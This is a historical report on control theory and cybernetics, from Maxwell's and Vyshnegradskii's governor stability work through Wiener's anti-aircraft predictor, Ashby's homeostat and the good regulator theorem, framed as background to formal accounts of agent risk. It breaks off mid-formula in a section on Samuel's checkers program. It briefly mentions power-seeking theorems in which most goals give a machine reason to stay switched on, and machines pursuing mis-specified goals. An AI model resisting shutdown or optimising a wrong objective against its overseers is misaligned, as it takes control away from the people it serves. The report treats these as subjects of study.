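# Controllers, goals and risk: how control theory came to describe the dangers of autonomous agents

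## The steam-engine governor and the basic terms of control

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how one device can control another's behaviour, such as by holding an engine at a chosen speed, a ship on a heading, or a telephone amplifier's signal at a constant strength. Its mathematics began with the steam engine. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out when a speed regulator steadies an engine and when it makes the engine shake. Control theory could therefore describe a kind of failure mathematically by 1868, but theorems in which a machine's own objective is the source of harm date only from the 2010s, about 150 years later. They include the power-seeking theorems, which show that under certain assumptions most goals give a machine a reason to stay switched on. Much of the mathematics behind these later theorems existed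 by 1960.

In this report, a *formal account of agent risk* means a later kind of result, which assumes that every part of a machine works as designed and derives the harm from the objective the machine pursues. Maxwell's theory is not such an account. The objective in his equations is a steady speed, which is harmless, and problems arise when the machine fails to reach it.

### How the governor works

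A steam engine slows down when its load rises and speeds up when its load falls. This was a problem in textile mills, where each loom connected to the engine added load and all the looms needed to run at the same speed. Windmills had posed a similar problem. In *Control*, a survey of the field's history, Åström and Kumar (2014) trace the centrifugal governor to a windmill device of 1745, which James Watt adapted to the steam engine in the late 1780s.

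In Watt's governor, a belt or a set of gears from the engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle, and two heavy balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards. The rising arms pull on a linkage that narrows the steam valve, and with less steam the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink, the valve opens and the engine speeds up. Nobody has to measure the load. The mathematicians Ball and Holmes point out in *Dynamical Systems, Stability, and Chaos* that the departure from the desired speed itself sets off the correction.

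This machine illustrates most of the vocabulary of control theory. The *plant* is the thing being controlled, here the engine and the looms it drives. The governor is the *controller*, the part that turns a measurement (the speed of the spindle) into an action (how far to open the valve). Its *goal* is the speed that the builder wants it to hold. The weights and levers are arranged so that the engine settles at that speed, and the word "goal" doesn't imply that the governor wants anything. A *disturbance* is an outside change that pushes the plant off its goal, such as an extra loom or a drop in steam pressure. The *feedback loop* runs from speed to balls to valve to steam and back to speed. *Stability* means that disturbances die out as they travel round the loop instead of growing.

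Watt's governor does not restore the exact speed. To keep the valve wider open against a heavier load, the balls must hang lower, and they hang lower only if the spindle turns more slowly. The engine settles a little below its old speed and stays there. Maxwell put this into one line of algebra. Let V be the normal speed, P the driving power, R the resistance, and F the strength of the correction for each unit of excess speed. The machine then settles at

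speed = V + (P − R)/F.

If R rises, the speed stays permanently lower. A larger F reduces the shortfall but never removes it. Maxwell, following the engineer C. W. Siemens, preferred to call such devices "moderators", and he listed Watt's among them. He kept the word "governor" for machines in which excess speed drives a separate moving piece that keeps adding resistance as long as the speed is too high. That piece can come to rest only at the normal speed. Engineers now call a correction *proportional* when it grows with the present error, and *integral* when it adds the error up over time. Integral action removes the shortfall in speed. Åström and Kumar date the first governor that used it to around 1790, which makes it almost as old as Watt's device.

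### Hunting and the roots of an equation

Delay can make a governor fail. Suppose a worker connects another loom and the engine slows. The balls sink and the valve opens, but the heavy flywheel takes time to gain speed. By the time the engine is back at its set speed, the valve is too far open, and the engine overshoots. The balls then rise and close the valve, again too late, and the engine drops below its set speed. The engine settles if each overshoot is smaller than the last, but if each is larger, the speed swings more and more widely and the governor's corrections make the error worse. Nineteenth-century engineers called this *hunting*.

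According to *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021), England had about 75,000 steam engines with Watt governors in 1868. The paper adds that engines often ran unstably and that accidents were quite common, because builders had no theory for choosing a governor's dimensions.

Maxwell considered how a small disturbance could affect a machine running at its normal speed. The disturbance can grow steadily, shrink steadily, or swing back and forth, with the swings getting larger or smaller. A good governor allows only the motions that shrink.

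For small disturbances, the laws of motion reduce to a linear differential equation whose solutions are sums of terms of the form e^(nt), where t is time. Substituting e^(nt) into the equation gives a polynomial whose roots are the possible values of n. A real root gives a disturbance that shrinks if n is negative and grows if n is positive. A pair of complex roots a ± bi gives a swing of the form e^(at) cos(bt), where b determines how fast the machine swings and a determines whether the swings die away. The engine's motion is therefore stable exactly when every root has a negative real part.

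Maxwell carried the calculation through for a governor by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. This was a laboratory instrument. The Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* explains that it controlled the spinning coil in the experiments that determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. In Jenkin's design a whirling piece rubs against a loose wheel, and the wheel, as it turns, tightens a brake on the main shaft. Let M be the moment of inertia of the machine (its resistance to a change in rotation) and B that of the loose wheel. Let F be the turning force on the wheel per unit of excess speed, Y the drag on the wheel, and G the braking that the wheel applies per unit of its own movement. The roots then satisfy

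MBn³ + (MY + FB)n² + FYn + FG = 0,

and the motion is stable when

(F/M + Y/B) × (Y/B) > G/B.

G, the power of the brake, appears only on the right side of the inequality, so the inequality fails if the builder raises G far enough. Maxwell's remedy was to hang the governor's weight in a thick liquid, which increases the drag, Y, on the left side only.

Jenkin's governor had integral action and held its exact speed whenever it was stable, but it could become unstable. Maxwell reports that adjustments made it regulate more and more rapidly until "a dancing motion of the governor" set in and the main shaft began to jerk. He thought that raising any machine's governing power past a certain limit would usually turn a disturbance into "an oscillating and jerking motion, increasing in violence", until the governor reached the end of its travel. He remarked that inventors tended to miss this because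 they naturally focused on how the machine was designed to act.

### The stability criteria

Maxwell found complete conditions for stability only for equations up to the third degree. A compound governor he studied led to an equation of the fifth degree, for which he found two necessary conditions but could not show that they were sufficient. He said he hoped mathematicians would take up the subject.

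Ivan Vyshnegradskii, an engineer and professor in St Petersburg, came to the problem independently in 1876 and treated the case that mattered in a factory, a steam engine with a Watt governor. Write b for the friction in the governor, m for the mass of a ball, J for the moment of inertia of the flywheel, ω for the running speed and L for the load. In the form that Ball and Holmes derive, his condition for stability is

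(bJ/m) × (ω/2L) > 1.

In the same equations, the settled speed falls by ω/2L for each small unit of extra load, so the second factor measures the governor's droop. A governor that holds its speed more closely under load has less droop and is therefore closer to instability. The control engineer Åström sets out the resulting design rules in his lecture *Governors and Stability Theory*. Heavier balls, less friction, a lighter flywheel and less "nonuniformity" of speed all harm stability. A builder trying to improve the engine by oiling the joints, or by adjusting it to hold its speed more exactly, could cause the hunting he wanted to prevent.

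Edward Routh, who had studied at Cambridge with Maxwell, found a stability test that works for a polynomial of any degree and needs only arithmetic on its coefficients. The James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015) notes that his solution won the Adams Prize of 1877, with Maxwell as examiner. Adolf Hurwitz, a mathematician in Zurich, derived an equivalent test in 1895 using determinants, after his colleague Aurel Stodola brought him a problem about water turbines. According to Åström and Kumar, Routh and Hurwitz did not know of each other's work. In 1892, Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced a method that does not require finding roots or solving the equations. If one can find a quantity, similar to energy, that is positive everywhere except at the resting point and falls along every possible motion, the machine must come to rest there.

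Lyapunov's method was needed because the tests on roots use a linear equation that is only an approximation near the steady speed, so they hold only for small disturbances. Vyshnegradskii had conjectured that his condition was enough for a disturbance of any size. Others doubted this because dry friction in the joints makes the true equations discontinuous, and Andronov and Maier proved it only in the 1940s, as Kuznetsov and colleagues relate. For some related machines the conjecture is false. A model of Watt's governor with a servo motor (an added power drive) can pass the test near its resting point and still oscillate forever if it starts far enough away. The original problem is still used as a test case for such questions and is the subject of *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations* (2025).

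Engineers made little use of Maxwell's paper at first. According to the historian Stuart Bennett, cited in Åström's lecture, this was because Maxwell had written about special instruments, and for many years his stability conditions were known only to a small circle of scientists. Vyshnegradskii's work was read by engine builders, for whom he had written it.

### When a controller presses too hard

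The difficulty appears in a plant made of three equal stages in a row, each of which follows its input with a delay. Engineers call such a stage a *lag*. Its output moves towards its input at a rate equal to the remaining gap, so it covers about 63% of that gap in one unit of time. The controller measures the error, which is the goal minus the output of the third stage, and feeds K times that error into the first stage. The number K, called the *gain*, sets how strongly the controller responds to a given error.

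If the system settles, the output equals K times the error, so the remaining error is 1/(1 + K) of the goal. A designer who wants accuracy will therefore prefer a large K. With K = 4 the output settles 20% short of the goal, and with K = 7 it settles 12.5% short.

The roots set a limit to this. They satisfy

(s + 1)³ + K = 0,

where s has the same role as Maxwell's n. One root is real and always negative. The other two have the real part −1 + ½K^(1/3), which is negative only while the cube root of K is below 2, that is, while K is below 8.

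| Gain K | Steady error | Size of each swing relative to the one before | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% | settles almost at once |
| 4 | 20% | 39% | settles after a few swings |
| 7 | 12.5% | 85% | settles slowly |
| 8 | never settles | 100% | oscillates without end |
| 10 | never settles | 130% | swings grow until something limits or breaks them |

The number 8 comes from how the three lags change a wave. At one frequency, each lag delays the wave by a sixth of a cycle and halves its height, so after three lags the wave is half a cycle late and an eighth of its original height. A correction that arrives half a cycle late reinforces the error it was meant to cancel. If the controller also multiplies the correction by 8, it comes back at full strength and the oscillation sustains itself.

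Integral action removes the steady error even at a low gain, but it adds a delay of its own. If the controller in this example acts only on the accumulated error, the loop becomes unstable once the gain passes 8/9.

Every row of the table has the same harmless goal, a constant output. Between K = 7 and K = 10, the only change is how strongly the controller acts to reach it. Stronger pursuit of a harmless goal can thus be dangerous, and engineers have been able to prove this since the nineteenth century. The proof still falls short of a formal account of agent risk, because the danger comes from delay in the loop. A plant with a single lag would tolerate any gain.

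### From engines to amplifiers

Fifty years later the same problem turned up in telephone lines. Long lines needed many amplifiers in a row, and each one distorted the signal a little more. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, saw that he could cancel most of the distortion by building an amplifier with far more gain than he needed and feeding part of its output back to the input in reverse. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) presented the benefits of this design and the principle for avoiding what telephone engineers called "singing", the electrical form of hunting. His patent took nine years, partly, Åström and Kumar write, because the examiners did not believe that a loop with a gain of several hundred could be stable. *Introduction to stabilized feed-back amplifiers* (Friedland, 1999) describes how Black turned for help to his colleague Harry Nyquist,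 who replied in 1932 with a new test. Nyquist followed waves of every frequency once round the loop and examined their size and timing on return, much as the wave argument above does for a single frequency, instead of looking for roots. Another Bell engineer, Hendrik Bode, then proved that even in a stable loop, using feedback to reduce sensitivity to disturbances at some frequencies increases it at others.

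### Cost functions, agents and decision processes

Watt's governor follows a fixed rule without comparing outcomes. Its builder chose the rule, which sets how far the valve opens at each height of the balls. Later controllers start with a score for outcomes and derive the rule from it, so describing them requires some further terms.

A *cost function* is a formula that scores outcomes, with lower scores for better ones. For an engine with a set speed of 60 turns a minute, the designer might square the error at each reading and add up the results. Readings of 58, 61 and 60 would then score 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. A *reward function* is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. Anything the formula leaves out does not affect the score. This formula leaves out fuel, so a controller that minimises it will burn any amount of coal to reduce the error by a fraction of a turn.

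An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over time to pursue a goal. In this broad sense, a governor is a very simple agent, though most writers reserve the word for systems that choose actions based on their expected results.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model of such choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For the engine, the states might be "slow", "right" and "fast", and the actions "open the valve" and "close the valve". Opening the valve in the state "slow" might lead to "right" four times in five and to "fast" otherwise. Solving the MDP means finding a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state, that earns the highest total reward over time. In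 reinforcement learning, a machine learns such a policy by trial and error. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a parallel to optimal control, with an agent that minimises cumulative cost or maximises reward.

### Three questions

We can compare the governor with later machines by asking who sets the goal, what lies inside the feedback loop, and what counts as danger.

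The builder sets the governor's goal by gearing the spindle and adjusting the linkage to the valve. An attendant with a spanner can change the goal later, but the governor cannot, because moving the valve does not alter the gearing or the length of a lever. This is a *goal set from outside*, unlike a *goal set inside the loop*, which the system can revise while it runs.

The loop contains the spindle, the balls, the linkage, the valve, the steam and the flywheel. The looms and the boiler lie outside it and appear in Maxwell's and Vyshnegradskii's equations only as disturbances. The equations have no variables for people, such as the mill owner who chose the speed or the attendant who can shut off the steam, so they cannot describe any effect the governor has on them.

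In this theory, danger means a root with a positive real part. Real accidents lay behind the mathematics, but it describes only whether a disturbance grows, so an engine that ran steadily at a recklessly high speed would pass Maxwell's test. Instability is both a danger to the engineer and a failure to meet the goal, because a hunting engine misses its set speed and would score badly on any sensible cost function for speed.

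## Cybernetics: the gun predictor and the homeostat

Watt's governor responds to an engine's current speed, but an anti-aircraft gun must aim at where an aircraft will be, because its shell may take twenty seconds to get there. During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict this position. The attempt led Wiener to *cybernetics*, a general study of control and communication in machines and animals. He named it after the Greek word for a steersman, which also gave English the word "governor", through Latin. In England, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own wiring until it became stable.

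### Forecasting an aircraft's path

As Wiener (1948) explains in *Cybernetics*, an aircraft moves at a considerable fraction of the speed of the shell, so the gun must aim at the point where the two will meet. The simplest prediction is that the aircraft will keep flying in a straight line. A pilot has good reason to do so, since every turn keeps him in danger for longer, but after the first shell bursts he will probably start to zigzag.

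The path an aircraft has just flown contains some information about the path it will fly next, because the pilot's choice of turns is limited. If he could turn freely and unpredictably, gunners would rarely hit him. Wiener saw several limits on that freedom. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot lose consciousness and may break up the aircraft. Moving the controls changes only the aircraft's acceleration, which takes time to alter its velocity and more time to alter its position. A pilot under fire also tends to fall back on the manoeuvres he learned in training.

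Mindell (1996) traces the project through the archives in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering from 1916 to 1945. In late 1940 Wiener tested a prediction circuit on the differential analyser, a mechanical computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That December he received a contract from the fire-control section of the National Defense Research Committee, which funded American weapons research. His first design followed smooth curves well, but a corner in the path made it oscillate violently. A circuit sensitive enough to follow a smooth curve closely also overreacted to sudden changes, including a human operator's jerky movements while tracking the target. Wiener concluded that this conflict was "in the order of things" and that no adjustment would remove it.

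He and Bigelow turned to statistics. Let x(t) be the aircraft's departure from a straight course at time t, and let h be the number of seconds ahead that the gunner needs to know. In a simplified version of their method, with one reading a second, the forecast is a weighted sum of past readings:

forecast of x(t + h) = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t − 1) + w₂x(t − 2) + …

The designer chooses the weights that minimize the forecast's average squared error. Expanding the square leaves only averages of products of two readings, so the best weights depend entirely on the path's *autocorrelation*, which is how strongly readings a given time apart resemble each other.

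Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between readings one second apart, 0.81 at two seconds, and so on, falling by a tenth each second. The best forecast then uses only the latest reading, multiplied by ρ, the correlation for the time ahead. The typical error, as a share of the aircraft's typical departure from its straight course, is √(1 − ρ²), which is 59% at two seconds, 94% at ten and 99% at twenty. At twenty seconds, the forecast is barely more accurate than assuming the aircraft will be back on its straight course.

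The real machine had the same difficulty. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian Peter Galison says that it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. Wiener also found that data from one pilot did little to help predict another's flight, so the machine had to start over with each target.

### Why the project ended

In July 1942 Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated the predictor to Warren Weaver, the mathematician in charge of the fire-control section, and several colleagues. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories operated it and recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". Weaver wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

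Mindell describes several reasons for doubt. The theory assumed a very long record of the aircraft's past, but gunners could track a target for only a few seconds before they needed a prediction. Starting and stopping so short a record also introduced errors. The machine needed a large and complicated electronic network. It also minimised the wrong quantity, because a shell destroys an aircraft only if it bursts within about ten metres, and beyond that the size of the miss makes no difference.

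For example, suppose that one predictor misses by 20 metres on every shot, while another hits with half its shots and misses by 40 metres with the rest. Their mean squared errors are 400 and 800, so Wiener's criterion ranks the first predictor higher, although it never brings down an aircraft and the second succeeds half the time. In his 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, Wiener called the mean square the simplest criterion and "by no means the only usable one". In this case, a cost function that did not match the gun's purpose would have wasted shells, and the remedy was to choose a better one.

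Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories had meanwhile designed a much simpler predictor. Wiener's predictor did only marginally better on recorded flights. Wiener objected that two recorded courses were too few for a fair comparison, but by November 1942 Bigelow himself had concluded that the statistical method had no practical use in fire control at that time. The committee ended the project in January 1943. Mindell finds the decision a little odd, since Wiener's contracts had cost less than a third of one per cent of the fire-control budget and Weaver thought highly of the theory. After the war, engineers built much of the theory of optimal estimation and control on Wiener's report.

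The project also led engineers to count people as part of the loop. Maxwell had left them out of his equations, but Wiener needed to describe the gunner, who takes time to react and to turn the gun, and the enemy pilot, whose habits affect the path of the aircraft. He treated both as *servomechanisms*, devices that use feedback to follow a target. Mindell quotes a letter of May 1941 in which the MIT engineer Harold Hazen also proposed studying "the human being as a servo". Both men analysed people as components with delays and habits, and left out their role in choosing what the machine is for.

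Treating the pilot as a component also meant ignoring that he might deliberately mislead the predictor. Wiener later distinguished between two kinds of opponent, which he called devils. The Augustinian devil, like nature, is hard to understand but cannot change the rules, while the Manichean devil bluffs and changes strategy to win. The predictor's statistics suit an Augustinian opponent, but a pilot who knew how the machine worked could have flown a regular pattern for a few seconds and then broken it.

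### Purpose as correction by feedback

The failed predictor had a lasting influence on theory. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the gap between a present state and an intended one.

Wiener's example was picking up a pencil. A person decides to pick it up without choosing, or usually even knowing, which muscles to contract. The movement must therefore depend on signals to the nervous system about how far the hand still has to go. Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that too strong a correction should then make a hand hunt, as it does an engine. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, then at Harvard Medical School, whether any illness had this effect. He answered at once that doctors knew it as purpose tremor and often found it in patients with an injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain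 involved in movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This was a striking success for a guess that came from engineering, though similar oscillations do not prove similar mechanisms.

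The paper studies an object only through its inputs and outputs and ignores what it is made of. It calls behaviour *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. The paper then divides behaviour four times, and each division after the first applies only to the class in the "First class" column of the row above.

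| Question | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its output? | Active | Passive, such as a thrown stone |
| Does its behaviour aim at a goal? | Purposeful, such as a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless, or random |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological", such as a machine steering towards a moving light | Non-feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog |
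| Does it act on a forecast? | Predictive, such as a cat running to where a mouse will be | Non-predictive, such as an amoeba following a source |

Predictions can be classed by order, according to how many paths must be foreseen. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it needs to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. An anti-aircraft gunner must do the same for the shell and the aircraft.

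"Teleology" is the old philosophical word for explanation by purpose. By the 1940s it had a bad reputation, because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Rosenblueth and colleagues avoided this problem by using the word only for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A homing torpedo turns because of an error signal it receives now, so its behaviour can have a purpose and still have ordinary causes.

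The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition in 1950. According to Najafi and Galison, he thought it so broad that it excluded nothing, and so empty that it had no overlap with what people mean by purpose. By that definition, a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve would have a purpose, because it reaches a definite relation in time to another event. So would a brick that falls from a building and kills a passer-by, because it reaches a definite relation in space to another object. Even a roulette wheel would acquire a purpose if someone weighted its rim with lead. The clock and the roulette wheel are good counterexamples because the 1943 paper itself uses them as cases of machines without a purpose.

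In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied that the weighted wheel was purposeful but passive, whereas a guided missile is active. They also held that humans, as objects of scientific enquiry, do not differ from machines. Accepting the wheel as purposeful concedes a lot, because few people would say that a weighted wheel is trying to do anything. Taylor's examples therefore defeat the broad definition of purpose, but not the narrower one that requires feedback, at least as a description of a kind of machine. No signal from midnight corrects the clock and no signal from the passer-by steers the brick, so neither counts as teleological under the narrower definition.

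The narrow definition became influential. Cybernetics took shape at the ten Macy conferences, held between 1946 and 1953. The second conference brought sociologists, psychologists and anthropologists together to discuss teleological mechanisms in society (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025, *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*).

Under this definition, an observer identifies a machine's goal by watching where its corrections lead. A torpedo that turns round and homes in on the ship that launched it is therefore as purposeful as one that hits the enemy, and it has reached its goal. Neither Taylor's objection nor the reply addresses this consequence. The crew would say that something had gone badly wrong, but the definition refers only to the torpedo's position relative to the target it is following. Describing the crew's complaint would require a second target, the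 one they intended.

### Ashby's homeostat

Wiener's predictor needed a designer who knew the statistics of flight or had built a device to collect them. Ashby was interested in how a machine could become stable when nobody had worked out the right settings. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he set out to explain how the nervous system produces adaptive behaviour, assuming that it works mechanically. He had already built a machine to illustrate his answer, the homeostat, at Barnwood House, a mental hospital near Gloucester, and had described it in 1948. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared its appearance to four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each.

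Each of the four units sends a current to the other three and back to itself, and the size of the current depends on the position of the unit's magnet. The currents arriving at a unit push its magnet, so a disturbance to one magnet spreads to all the others. An operator can adjust the connections by hand, with thirty-two settings in all according to an online account by Strix Research. With some settings the magnets return to the centre after a push, and with others they move to the ends of their travel.

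Ashby then replaced some of the hand settings with *uniselectors*, stepping switches with twenty-five positions each. He took the values at these positions from a table of random numbers. Four such switches have 390,625 combinations. A relay moves a switch to its next position only when a magnet has swung too far from the centre. If the new combination is also unstable, a magnet swings out again and the relay moves the switch again. Once the machine reaches a stable combination, the magnets stay near the centre, so the switching stops.

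A model with two units shows how this works. Let x and y be the positions of two needles, and suppose that the switches have set the rates at which they move to

rate of x = −x + 2y, rate of y = x − y.

Maxwell's test from the last section applies. The roots satisfy n² + 2n − 1 = 0, and one of them is about 0.41, so a small push grows until a needle passes its limit. Now suppose that the next position of the switch reverses the connection from x to y:

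rate of x = −x + 2y, rate of y = −x − y.

The roots now satisfy n² + 2n + 3 = 0. Both have real part −1, so the needles swing back to the centre. The machine reached this stable arrangement without calculating any roots, by keeping the first wiring that did not drive a needle past its limit.

Ashby called this property *ultrastability*. A stable machine recovers from a disturbance using its existing wiring, and an ultrastable one also changes that wiring when it fails. If an operator swaps two wires on a homeostat, the machine can search again for a stable arrangement and settle into it. A governor cannot rearrange itself, so if its linkage were reversed, it would open the valve further as the engine sped up.

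Random search takes more tries as a machine grows. With one needle, half of all random settings are stable. With two needles, and four coefficients drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, a quarter are stable, so the machine needs four tries on average. The share keeps falling as the number of needles increases. Random search worked for Ashby's four units, but it would be very slow in a large machine in which every part affects every other part.

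The quantities that trigger a change of wiring stand for what Ashby called *essential variables*, which an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as its blood temperature. The goal is to stay within those limits, and the homeostat keeps any wiring that achieves this instead of searching for the best one.

The builder chooses the homeostat's limits and the machine cannot move them, so its goal is set from outside even though it revises its own controller while it runs. Its feedback loop includes the controller's settings, which in Watt's engine only the builder or the attendant could change. Danger still means that a variable leaves its limits, and the homeostat changes those settings only after this has happened. That is acceptable for a needle on a bench, but a patient or an aircraft might not survive the first failure.

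Another limitation is that the mechanism responds only to the variables connected to its relay. If it controlled the heating of one room, it might find a setting that kept the room warm by drawing all the heat from the rest of the building. The search would stop there because the room's temperature would stay within its limits. The other rooms' temperatures could not restart the search because they are not connected to the relay.

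### How many responses a regulator needs

Ashby also described a limit that applies to any regulator, whatever its construction. Under his *law of requisite variety*, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as the variety of its own responses allows.

In this example, a regulator faces six possible disturbances and has two responses, A and B. It sees the disturbance before choosing a response. The table below shows the outcome of each combination as a letter.

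| Disturbance | Outcome of response A | Outcome of response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | q |
| 2 | q | p |
| 3 | r | s |
| 4 | s | r |
| 5 | t | u |
| 6 | u | t |

If the regulator always gives the same response, all six outcomes can occur. If it gives A to disturbances 1, 3 and 5 and B to the others, only p, r and t occur. Three is the fewest outcomes it can achieve. No letter appears twice in the same column, so each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance. With two responses, at most two disturbances can lead to the same outcome, so six disturbances must lead to at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 outcomes.

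The argument assumes that no outcome repeats within a column, meaning that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Real systems often violate this assumption. A heavy flywheel absorbs small changes in load before the governor acts, and a thick wall keeps out many kinds of weather. If two disturbances could lead to the same outcome under the same response, the minimum in this example would fall from three outcomes to two.

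The law also has a form that takes account of how often each event happens. It uses *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits: two equally likely events have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and an event that is certain has none. With D for the disturbances, R for the responses and Z for the outcomes,

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

Under the condition above, anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance, so the uncertainty about D is no greater than the joint uncertainty about R and Z, which is at most H(R) + H(Z). In the example, the disturbances have an entropy of log₂6 ≈ 2.58 bits if they are equally likely, and the two responses have at most 1 bit. The outcome therefore has at least 1.58 bits, the entropy of three equally likely outcomes.

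The inequality limits every regulator that meets its condition, however clever. If a regulator has only two responses and its designer needs a single outcome, the designer must add responses, remove some disturbances, or put a buffer such as a flywheel between the disturbances and the outcome. Having many responses does not guarantee success, since a regulator may use them badly.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

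Ashby's last major result on regulation seemed to go further. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anyone who builds a regulator must also build a model of what it regulates. They thought the result would justify engineers who begin with a model. They also thought it would give the study of the brain a theoretical basis, since a brain that regulates well would have to model its surroundings.

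Their example of a typical act of regulation, a hunter firing at a pheasant, is close to Wiener's wartime problem. The disturbances are the bird's angle, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. The system consists of the bird and the gun, and the regulator is whatever happens in the hunter's brain. The outcome is good if the shot hits the bird.

Conant and Ashby distinguish two ways of regulating. When a cow's blood cools, its muscles and liver produce more heat, which is *error control*. The cow also starts to warm itself when cold air reaches its skin, before its blood has cooled, which is *cause control*. Error control must leave some variation in what it regulates, because it cannot begin until something has gone wrong. The governor works this way, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had treated this pattern as the defining feature of purposeful behavior, but Conant and Ashby called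 it "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method".

For the theorem, they define regulation as successful when it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as small as possible. Let S now stand for the states of the system. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. The proof has two steps.

The first step shows that in any one state, an optimal regulator never spreads its responses over different outcomes. Suppose it sometimes chose a response leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to z₂, and these outcomes had overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Shifting a tenth of the total probability from the second response to the first would change the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 and reduce the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator was not optimal.

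The second step removes unnecessary randomness. If several responses in a state all lead to the same outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without doing worse. The simplest optimal regulator therefore assigns exactly one response to each state of the system. This *mapping*, or function, from states to responses is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

The proof is sound, but it supports much less than the title claims, because a mapping can send many states to the same response. If a room's temperature stays constant in any weather as long as the window is shut, the best regulator keeps the window shut. That is a valid mapping from weather to response, but it contains no information about the weather. According to the paper's summary, a regulator must be *isomorphic* with its system, which normally means that their structures correspond one to one. The regulator in this example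 does not meet that condition, because it responds to all weather in the same way.

In the theorem, the regulator can also respond directly to the state of the system, so it does not have to infer a hidden state, remember the past or predict anything, the tasks an engineer would usually want a model for. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators may be equally successful without being models, but they call these regulators unnecessarily complex. They also concede that "model" has so many definitions that "one could make practically any assertion one likes" true by choosing among them.

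One way to obtain a stronger conclusion is to give the regulator a harder task. It must observe the system, store something in memory, and act only after being told which of several goals to pursue. It can store two observations in the same way only if, for every goal, some action is best for both. If each pair of observations calls for different actions under at least one goal, the memory must distinguish all the observations.

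An engine's load may be light, medium or heavy. If the only goal is to keep the engine turning at any speed, a wide-open valve may work for all three loads, and the regulator does not need to store anything. If the regulator might later be instructed to hold an exact speed, each load needs its own valve opening, so the regulator's memory must record which load is present. That record is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense. It is needed because the regulator must be ready to serve a range of goals, whereas the 1970 theorem deals with one fixed measure of success.

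### Regulation towards a bad outcome

Conant and Ashby first define regulation in terms of a set G of good outcomes, and a regulator succeeds if it keeps events inside G. For the theorem, they replace this criterion with low entropy, which depends on how predictable the outcomes are, regardless of whether they are good. One of their examples is air traffic control. If the only possible outcomes were a safe landing and a crash, an airport where every aircraft crashed would have zero outcome entropy, and its regulation would be perfect by this measure.

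The law of requisite variety also counts outcomes without regard to whether they are good or bad. In the table of six disturbances, one regulator can confine the outcomes to p, r and t, while another that reverses every choice confines them to q, s and u. Each leaves three outcomes, so the two are equal under the law, even if q, s and u are disasters.

Restoring G repairs the airport example, because the designer can leave crashes out of the good set, but it does not help when the designer chooses the wrong set. A theory of that mistake would need at least two scores, one that the machine pursues and one that matters to the people it affects, and would have to show how the second changes as the machine does better on the first. Wiener warned in 1960 about giving a machine the wrong purpose, but he did not put the argument in mathematical form. By 1970 cybernetics had theorems about how many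 responses a regulator needs and, under stated conditions, how those responses must depend on the system, but it had no comparable theorem about a regulator that works perfectly towards the wrong goal.

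## Samuel's checkers program and the 1960 dispute over machine purposes

Wiener's main evidence in 1960 was a program that played checkers. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written it to study how machines could learn, and after a few hours of practice it could beat him. Wiener concluded that people could lose effective control of a machine that learns. Samuel published a refutation four months later. They disagreed more about the implications of such programs than about how they work.

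### How the program chose a move

Samuel picked checkers because its rules are simple, yet no known procedure guaranteed a win or a draw. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and estimated which side was ahead in the resulting positions.

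The estimate was a weighted sum:

score = p × piece advantage + w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

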